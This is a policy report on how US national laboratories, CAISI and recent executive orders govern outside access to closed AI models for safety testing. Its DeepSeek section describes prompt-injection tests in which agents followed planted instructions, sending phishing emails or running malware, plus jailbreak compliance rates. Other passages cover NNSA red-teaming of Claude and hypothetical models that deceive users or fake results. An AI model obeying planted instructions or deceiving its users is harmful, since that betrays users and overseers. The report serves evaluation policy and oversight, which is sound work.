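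The agreement exempts third-party software only if it is commercially available, comes with a license and remains unmodified. A downloadable model such as Mistral Large 4 would probably qualify until the team fine-tuned it. A closed model's weights wouldn't qualify, because the developer sells access to the model, not the weights. A court might reject the government's claim because the university can't give away rights it doesn't own, but a developer is unlikely to lend its most valuable property on that basis.

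INCITE's pricing rules are more lenient. Using proprietary software or data doesn't by itself make a project proprietary, so a team at Oak Ridge or Argonne could study a closed model and still pay nothing if its results were open. Oak Ridge accepts both proprietary and export-controlled research under additional security measures, set out in OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024). Even with free access, protecting the developer's weights from disclosure depends on the center's user agreement and any extra terms the parties can negotiate.

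The paid agreement protects marked secrets, which helps the developer, but it is written for secrets that belong to the user. The university would have to mark the developer's weights as its own proprietary data. It would also have to pay the full cost without federal money, which excludes a team that relies on a federal research grant. In return, the university would get the right to keep its findings private. An independent evaluator doesn't want that right, and a developer might insist that the university use it.

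Several other clauses leave the university responsible for an asset it doesn't control:

- The user alone is responsible for the security of its files, and must decide whether the center's protections are good enough. INCITE warns that the centers can't guarantee zero risk.
- DOE and the laboratory can inspect every file on the machine to check that users obey the rules, so a developer would have to accept that government staff might open its weights.
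- The laboratory is responsible for a user's property only after gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. If the weights leaked, the developer would have no contract with the laboratory and would probably pursue the university, which could hardly cover the loss.

The developer also has no place in the publication process. It would probably want to check papers for trade secrets, and might ask the university for a veto. Berkeley Lab accepts publication restrictions on its own projects only with the director's written permission, according to its *Do I need a license to allow foreign national access*. Projects with such restrictions lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research, so the lab may have to check what each foreign researcher can see. If the lab's scientists joined the study, a veto could therefore exclude some of the team.

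Even applying is awkward, because INCITE doesn't allow proprietary information in proposals and NERSC treats every project's title and scope as public. The team couldn't tell reviewers about a new feature that made an unreleased model worth studying. It could ask for time to study "a frontier model", but reviewers might reasonably want to know which one.

DOE could solve the main data problem with powers it already has. The 2008 class waiver lets it forbid paying users at a particular facility from marking their results as proprietary, if it has a good enough program-related reason. The secrets that users brought in could still be protected, so the weights would stay confidential and the findings would be open, which is close to what a safety partnership needs. But somebody would have to pay the full cost with non-federal money, and laboratory scientists couldn't collaborate in the research.

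A federal grant might offer another way to get access. If a user's research has federal funding, the data terms of the grant override conflicting terms in NERSC's free agreement. The National Science Foundation could in principle write a grant that protected a third party's weights and required open results. The foundation would still need DOE's cooperation, because the grant wouldn't override the agreement's clauses on security, inspection or liability.

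The existing system's peer review and 14-day exchange of drafts are worth copying into any new contract. Peer review lets people other than the developer choose the question, although a panel for safety research would need to include AI researchers and decide in days or weeks. The exchange gives the laboratory time to object without giving it control.

Fixed terms are useful too, even though they cause many of the problems above. If every laboratory used the same publication clause, developers could not shop around for a more favorable one. Standard forms also save time. A university that signs NERSC's free agreement is covered for five years, with automatic renewal, and can add projects without negotiating again. A similar agreement with a developer could cover its future models.

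## What do the US government's testing agreements with AI developers provide?

Five American developers have signed agreements that cover future models with CAISI, not with a national laboratory. The agreements let government staff test models before public release, often with safeguards removed. An executive order in June 2026 added a second route for testing, which is partly classified and run mainly by security agencies.

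### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, it would receive major new models before and after their release. NIST said at the time that the evaluations would involve "deep collaboration and exploratory research" across a range of risks. It tied the work to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to voluntary commitments developers had made to his administration.

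The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its terms. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes these as earlier deals with the same three companies. The phrase better fits the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the ones announced in 2024.

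The stated purpose has also shifted. The 2026 announcement concentrates on national security and "the state of international AI competition". A study of whether a model flatters its users would have fitted the 2024 description easily, but might be harder to justify now. It could still qualify as "other research", which the new agreements also cover.

NIST has announced the agreements without publishing the contracts, so outsiders know what CAISI can do under them but not what a developer must do.

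| Subject | What NIST has disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI tests models before and after release | Whether it ever holds the weights, and how long it gets |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether CAISI can insist on this |
| Location | The agreements support testing in classified environments | Which tests happen there, and on whose computers |
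| People | Evaluators from across government may take part | Who tested which model |
| Results | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Most of the findings, and what developers changed in response |
| Publication | Nothing specific | Whether a developer can edit or block a report |

The unknown terms determine, for example, whether CAISI can fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities and whether a developer can withdraw if it dislikes a result.

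The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret. It averages about two evaluations a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for an organization with $10 million a year. But NIST counts evaluations from before and after release together and hasn't said how long a typical one takes. A week of running existing tests and three months of new experiments would each count as one evaluation.

CAISI convenes an interagency task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members bring expertise that CAISI lacks and regularly give feedback on evaluations. When the task force started in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Scientists from the weapons laboratories can grade tests that depend on nuclear secrets.

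TRAINS therefore already connects developers' models with laboratory scientists. A partnership for independent research could use this connection, but it would have to add people from outside the government and let them publish.

### The consortium

NIST has a separate arrangement that outside organizations can join. In February 2024 it launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, universities and nonprofits. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST and agreed to contribute resources such as technical expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or meeting space. They worked together on guidelines and methods for measuring AI systems.

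The consortium shows that NIST can sign similar CRADAs with hundreds of organizations, including rivals, without negotiating each one from scratch. But membership didn't entitle a university to test another member's model. A developer could contribute an engineer's time to a working group on evaluations without giving other members access to its models. CAISI has also used a CRADA for a narrower technical project with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools.

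### What CAISI has published

The 2024 agreements didn't prevent the institute from publishing results about an American developer's model. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the older models they tried. The report identified the tests, but readers couldn't tell from it what OpenAI might have asked the institutes to leave out.

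CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, was broader. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

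Two of the security tests are particularly relevant to safety research. In the first, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. In the second, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting past safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

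A gap that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the test. But CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so a reader might reasonably want someone else to repeat the comparison. Anyone can do that for DeepSeek, because its weights are available to download, but nobody outside government could repeat a test of an unreleased American model.

CAISI's reports became scarcer after the June order. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. According to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research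 on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help outside researchers and citing the work on DeepSeek as a public service.

Some work with outside companies has still reached the public. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. Independent researchers can run a published benchmark on any model they can access, but they can't learn from it how an unreleased model performed when the government tested it.

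### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, after months of argument within his administration. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Others wanted mandatory testing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who advises the president, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period. The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, compared with 90 in an earlier plan.

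Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up classified benchmarks for measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models". The benchmarks also set the threshold at which a model becomes covered.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies they must consult. The NSA director decides which models are covered.

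Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to several banks and electricity companies on October 1. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is covered. The NSA's director decides, using benchmarks that the public can't see.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access from September 1, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
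3. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
4. The partners get the model on October 1. The order sets no date for public release.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long the early-access stage may last. A model could in principle stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. The order also doesn't establish what happens if testers find something alarming on September 29.

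The benchmarks cover only hacking. Theo Bearman wants the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological and nuclear risks, as well as the ability to automate AI research (quoted in Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). CAISI can already test for some of these under its own agreements, but a model that is dangerously good at biology but unremarkable at hacking might never become a covered model.

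The order requires "appropriate" protection and nondisclosure of what the developer supplies, and lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It has no equivalent of the CRADA statute's normal five-year limit on withholding results. Researchers can't publish a classified finding until the government declassifies it, even if the developer has no objection.

**Licensing.** Section 3(c) of the order prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory licensing or preclearance scheme. It doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, so it is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that many accounts describe. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that could support compulsory licensing, so courts would probably have blocked such a scheme anyway.

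The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A researcher denied trusted partner status can't sue under it, and neither can a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, although the developer may have a claim under a contract or another law.

### What is known of the unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks.

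Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) contains the most detailed leak, which came from people briefed on those meetings. By their account, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part in the review.

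A developer would probably require a national laboratory to follow security rules like these before lending it a model. If the government published the rules, a laboratory could build a site that meets them and offer it for independent research.

The exclusion of open-weight models has little effect on outside researchers, who can download those models anyway, but it leaves a gap in the government's own scheme. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) observed that the models Washington worries about most include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American companies that publish their weights complained that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

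An unnamed White House official defended the secrecy to Axios, saying that the government needn't broadcast something just because it is unclassified. This is a weak defense of withholding the whole document. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But publishing the length of a review or the rules for choosing trusted partners wouldn't help anyone cheat. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export rules have long combined published thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, with classified methods of assessment.

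*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. In mid-October it was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer can also share its model with foreign governments. The answer to that last question could determine whether Britain's institute gets new American models in time to test them.

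Other changes that autumn added institutions but did not make the framework clearer. On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". According to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the companies promised internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, but none of this is legally binding.

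A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry out the accord. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The deadline therefore falls in about February 2027.

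CAISI lost some of its separation from the White House. The news site The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but couldn't immediately get a comment from the White House or the Commerce Department. Chris Fall was the center's director in May, but according to the Associated Press article at ABC News, it had no permanent leader by November. A developer or researcher who wants a lasting agreement with CAISI would have to negotiate with an organization whose leadership and chain of command are unsettled.

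### Is taking part voluntary?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict foreign countries' and foreign nationals' access to a technology, but this time Americans lost access too. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days. According to Forlini, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market.

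OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead began with a small group of partners, publicly saying that the government had requested this. It also told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The full release came on July 9, after what Axios described as a green light from the administration.

The critics come from both sides of American politics. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a scheme isn't voluntary when the government punishes one company for not complying and then asks the next to cooperate. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but expresses distrust of an administration that was already in court trying to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The right-leaning Foundation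 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the scheme as licensing in practice. It complains mainly that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to have a powerful model approved.

Part of the administration's answer is that the order calls the framework voluntary and says it does not authorize licensing. Officials have said they are working "hand-in-hand with American industry" instead of regulating from above. They can also point out that the export controls came from separate powers and responded to a specific security concern about two models. CSIS thought the order was, if anything, timid.

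The law doesn't require a developer to submit a model for testing under the framework. But a developer that refused in July 2026 would have known that the government could take a model off the market within days and had just done so. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a request was enough to change a release.

The evidence is limited, though. Both cases happened before the framework was complete, so they don't show how officials have used it since. When Google announced in July that it had also given the government early access to a hacking model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, it reported no comparable restriction. Developers may also have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security suggests that the largest companies could gain from a system in which they help choose who gets the best models, while smaller rivals struggle to join.

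In June, the government used this leverage to ask OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organizations with approved access, and the criteria for choosing them have not been published. Officials could also have requested places for university researchers, but neither they nor OpenAI has announced such a request.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer's own staff often use a model long before customers do. Joe O'Brien, a coauthor of the IAPS response, expects that companies may keep some of their strongest models entirely for internal use, either because releasing them would invite misuse or because the companies want to use them to speed up their own research. The order lets a developer ask about a model in development, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the period never begins if the developer plans no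 such release.

The framework seems to widen this gap. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to the people who spoke to Axios. The advantage of testing late is that the results apply to the version people will use. But it leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find, and the developer may already have been running the model internally for months.

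Serious incidents can happen during those months. Forlini reported that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. A review timed to a product launch could easily come too late for incidents like these.

CAISI's agreements are more flexible in this respect. Some of its 40 evaluations covered advanced models that hadn't been released by May 2026, so it has at least sometimes tested a model well before launch. The unpublished contracts determine whether it could demand a model that a developer never intended to sell. O'Brien recommends including powerful internal models in the classified benchmarking, whatever the developer plans to do with them.

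### What outside researchers can claim

None of these arrangements gives independent researchers a right to test closed models. CAISI's agreements are between the government and developers. The consortium admitted outsiders to joint projects but did not give them access to other members' models. The order mentions researchers only as people with whom officials may share assessments, and the role of its trusted partners is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Bearman found no apparent role for third-party evaluators in the benchmarking. He suggests standards for giving them access as part of a wider set of proposals for outside assessors.

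The accord's promise of independent audits may lead companies to bring in some evaluators, but the promise isn't binding, so a company could choose a friendly auditor or end the audit early without breaking any law.

Outside researchers have no secure right to publish, either. An expert who helped with a classified test would need the government's permission to describe it, and might need the developer's too. Researchers who work only with public models and benchmarks can publish freely, but they can't check what CAISI found when it tested a model before release. If CAISI discovered that a new model deceived its users, and the developer said it had fixed the problem, a university group would have no right to see the finding or to test the version that had failed.

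## What have national laboratories and AI developers done together so far?

OpenAI has let Los Alamos National Laboratory run o3, one of its closed models, on a government supercomputer. By August 2025 the model was running on a classified network, where scientists use it for national security research. Most joint work between laboratories and developers similarly uses models as tools for science. Some of it tests whether models are dangerous, and the best-documented product of that testing is a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

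### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of DOE that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and its laboratories are Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In April 2024, NNSA began working with Anthropic to find out whether Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (trying to get dangerous help out of it) in a secure environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership also aimed to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

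The two sides then built a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. They couldn't simply pool what they knew. NNSA had to keep weapons information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They worked around this in four steps, which Anthropic describes:

1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate questions about making weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
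2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more of them as a test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the weapons prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

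These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since the classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, 11 of them missed, and 80 harmless ones. A classifier that gets 80 harmless prompts right could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in general, or almost 40,000 in a million innocent conversations about nuclear topics. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and doesn't report holding back a separate set of prompts for a final check, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

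Anthropic next ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

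NNSA supplied knowledge that no company or university has, and its checks make the test more credible than one run by Anthropic alone. But Anthropic's account omits what NNSA found during the year of red-teaming, which outsiders would most like to know. It also omits the list of signs and the test prompts, so nobody can repeat the test from it. There are good reasons to withhold some of this, because a published list would help people phrase questions to avoid the filter.

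The classifier is a safeguard on Anthropic's service. It does not measure what Claude knows, and it gives no protection if someone steals the weights.

The most reusable part of the project is NNSA's list, which let people outside the government build a test from secret knowledge without learning the secrets. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could do the same with NNSA. NNSA could in principle give a similar list to university researchers, who could then run their own tests on any model they can access.

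### Biology tests at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos have worked together on biological risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions an earlier project that used wet labs, where people handle chemicals and living material, to assess whether advanced models could help create bioweapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says it also helped assess the reasoning of OpenAI's o1.

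A later announcement, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), describes joint evaluations of multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text. These evaluations are more realistic than a written quiz because a beginner whose cell culture has died could show the model a photograph and ask what went wrong. The answer might matter more than the model's knowledge of theory.

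None of the three announcements gives results. They don't report how many people took part, which tasks they attempted or whether the model made them more successful. They are evidence that a developer and a laboratory can agree to run such tests, but a reader can't use them to judge how dangerous the models were.

### Models at work in the laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put a reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. It planned to work with Microsoft on the deployment. Los Alamos then moved the machine to a classified network and announced in August that Venado was running o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory's plans for the machine include studying how plutonium ages and working on "effective guardrails against biological threats".

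Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos says in these announcements who holds o3's weights. o3 can't run on Venado unless its weights are in the machine's memory, so a working copy must be at the government site. Laboratory staff may still not be free to inspect it, because the files could be encrypted whenever the model isn't running and the contract could forbid staff to open them.

Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the OpenAI model. A university group without security clearances couldn't use it on a classified network, even if OpenAI had no objection.

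It is unclear whether the laboratories may study o3 itself, such as by fine-tuning it or reading its activations. The work on biological guardrails might involve testing the model or only using it to analyze threats. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its own researchers with security clearances. If OpenAI also has a say in other uses, it could reject an experiment designed to expose a flaw in o3.

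A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter needs 25 accelerators, and Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer has about 100 times that many. The laboratory also has a secure building and, apparently, a copy of one of OpenAI's closed models. Its scientists may need little more than OpenAI's permission to do safety research that no university could do.

Much less is public about Livermore. Anthropic mentions "rolling out Claude" there in one line of its announcement of a multi-year partnership with DOE, without saying whether Claude runs on the laboratory's own machines, how many people use it or what they may test. If Livermore's scientists use Claude through an ordinary online service, they have no more access to its weights than any other customer.

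The wider DOE partnership is also vague. Anthropic "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and engineers who would build agents and connect the model to scientific instruments. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE that likewise leaves the terms of each project to later agreements. Those agreements would have to establish what laboratory scientists may do with the models.

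### What the Genesis Mission order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025, creating the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program to speed up research by connecting government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

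Section 5(c) matters most for a safety partnership, because it orders DOE to write the kinds of rules and contracts that such a partnership would use. Under White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of the order, the energy secretary must produce:

- standard partnership agreements, including CRADAs, data-use agreements and model-sharing agreements;
- policies on trade secrets and on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including inventions from experiments that an AI directs;
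- uniform rules on cybersecurity and data access for outsiders who use the mission's data, models and computers;
- procedures for vetting those outsiders.

Other parts of the order set deadlines of 60 to 270 days, but section 5(c) sets none. It also leaves "model-sharing" undefined. The term could cover a developer that lends a closed model to a laboratory, or a laboratory that gives a company a model trained on government data. The order doesn't mention testing commercial models for danger, but it requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit". DOE could cite this phrase to support a clause guaranteeing publication.

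In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that an executive order can't create new funding or legal authority. They also found that the Genesis Mission order left open who could use the mission's computing platform and how DOE would vet them. They expected the first users to be federal researchers and a small group of partners.

DOE's August 2026 order on CRADAs partly overlaps with the first task, but it is unclear whether DOE has adopted a standard model-sharing agreement. Such an agreement could answer the open questions about Venado: who controls the copy of the weights, and what laboratory scientists may do to the model.

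The energy secretary also had to send the President a report on the mission by November 24, 2026, describing the scope and results of partnerships with companies and the progress toward shared access to computing. The order does not require the secretary to publish the report, and no public copy appears to have been released by early December.

### The $2.4 billion in pledges

In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a hub formed in February for joint work between government and industry. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. Nvidia will spread its share over five years and place its hardware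 and software in the national laboratories, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*.

Tools and credits are less flexible than cash. A laboratory can't use OpenAI credits to hire an evaluator or test a competitor's model. A credit may also cost the issuing company much less than its face value. Even so, the sums are large compared with the government's spending on testing. OpenAI's pledge alone is 20 times CAISI's annual allocation.

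Companies are also prominent in the mission's research grants. DOE required large teams applying for a $293 million funding round to include an industry partner, and encouraged small teams to have one. An independent group that wanted to lead a large safety project in that round would have had to find a company willing to join. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards. By October the mission's first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

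### The jointly funded supercomputers

DOE usually buys its supercomputers through competitive bidding. In October 2025 it announced a different model, in which a company invests alongside the department and the two share the computing power. The announcements don't establish that the companies own part of the machines.

| Machine | Laboratory and companies | Who pays | Who gets the machine time | Status |
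|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD | DOE and AMD; split not published | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users, including AMD | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, with AMD and HPE | DOE, through an ordinary purchase | No split published | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | Shared; split not published | Shared; split not published | Planned, with 10,000 accelerators |
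| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | Shared; split not published | Shared; split not published | Planned, with 100,000 accelerators |

The terms for Discovery are slightly uncertain. In The Star's *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), a department official says the companies are providing the machines and the capital for both Oak Ridge systems. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) applies the new model only to Lux and calls Discovery a traditional procurement. The department's announcement is probably more reliable.

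*DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the laboratories' spokespeople wouldn't give further details of who was paying how much. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from Oak Ridge at roughly what it costs to provide. If so, AMD will be paying for its machine time rather than simply receiving it in return for its investment.

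Lux is the only one of the four with detailed public terms. Oak Ridge's computing center, OLCF, runs the machine for DOE and expects it to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD will use some of the other half for development and testing, and will offer some to new partners. The new partners pay the normal rate for proprietary use and must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period.

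That minimum would exclude most independent evaluators. One Lux node has eight accelerators with 288 GB each, or about 2.3 TB in total, which is just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. Two nodes would leave plenty of room, and the 400-hour agent evaluation described earlier would use 800 node-hours on them if it ran at the same speed. The minimum purchase is more than 200 times that. An evaluator could instead seek time from the Genesis half, but would have to persuade DOE that testing an AI model for danger serves a mission to speed up science.

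The two Argonne machines, Equinox and Solstice, are much larger, and their plans are less certain. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) expected Equinox to arrive in 2026, but in mid-2026 *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing center (ALCF), still described both systems as in the early stages of development. Argonne says both will be on its campus. Lockwood found it unclear who is paying for Solstice.

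If DOE builds these machines, it could depend less on developers. The department wants scientists to use them to train new frontier models for open science. Equinox alone would have 2.5 times as many accelerators as Mistral used to train Large 4. A laboratory that trained its own large model would have the weights, the training data and the full record of how the model's behavior developed, and could share all of this with outside researchers. But the laboratory would need enough machine time and skilled staff, and its model might still lag behind the best commercial ones.

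### Can a laboratory test its own suppliers?

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now give the laboratories models, engineers and credits. The laboratories would be evaluating models from these same companies. By January 2025, scientists across the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. If one of those laboratories discovered that a new OpenAI model sometimes faked its results and published the finding, the laboratory could lose access to the next model and would also cast doubt on its own research.

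Nvidia and AMD have a less direct interest. Neither would usually be the subject of a frontier model evaluation, but both sell chips to developers, so they could lose sales if a test result delayed a model or made customers wary of AI. They also have influence through the machines.

An April 2026 letter to the energy and defense secretaries, posted on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, raised a related concern about Slurm, software that many supercomputers use to decide which jobs run and when. The letter warned that Nvidia's commitments don't oblige the company to make every future Slurm feature open source. Lux uses Slurm, although its chips come from AMD. Oak Ridge has some protection because Lux also supports Kubernetes, another way to schedule work.

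There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding to please one of these companies. This is weak reassurance, because the public accounts of their joint safety work contain so few findings.

The best argument for these ties is that without them a laboratory would have had little to test. NNSA's staff learned about Claude's failures by spending a year trying to cause them. Los Alamos and OpenAI worked together on safety before OpenAI agreed to put its models on Venado, and that work may have helped build the trust the agreement required. The agreement is also a useful precedent for independent research, because it shows that a developer will let a closed model run inside a government laboratory when the terms suit the developer.

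Using the models every day builds skill too. At an event held by OpenAI and the laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists at nine sites tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and reported how well the models did. A chemist who has seen a model make plausible mistakes is better able to write a test that catches them. OpenAI also gets expert feedback on its products.

Having several suppliers also helps, as would having several sponsors. This protection is weaker when a finding applies to all developers, for example that none of their models can be trusted to run experiments unsupervised.

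Laboratory employees have so far gained most of the skill and access. A developer and a laboratory that wanted to include outside researchers could sensibly start with an older model. For example, OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3, so letting cleared outside researchers study o3 at Los Alamos would risk fewer trade secrets than letting them study its latest model.

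## How can the developer's weights and the evaluator's tests both be protected?

Testing a closed model puts either the weights or the test at risk of leaking, depending on whether the developer lends the model to a laboratory or the evaluator runs the test on the developer's servers. Both parties would be safest sharing nothing, but the test has to be run on the model.

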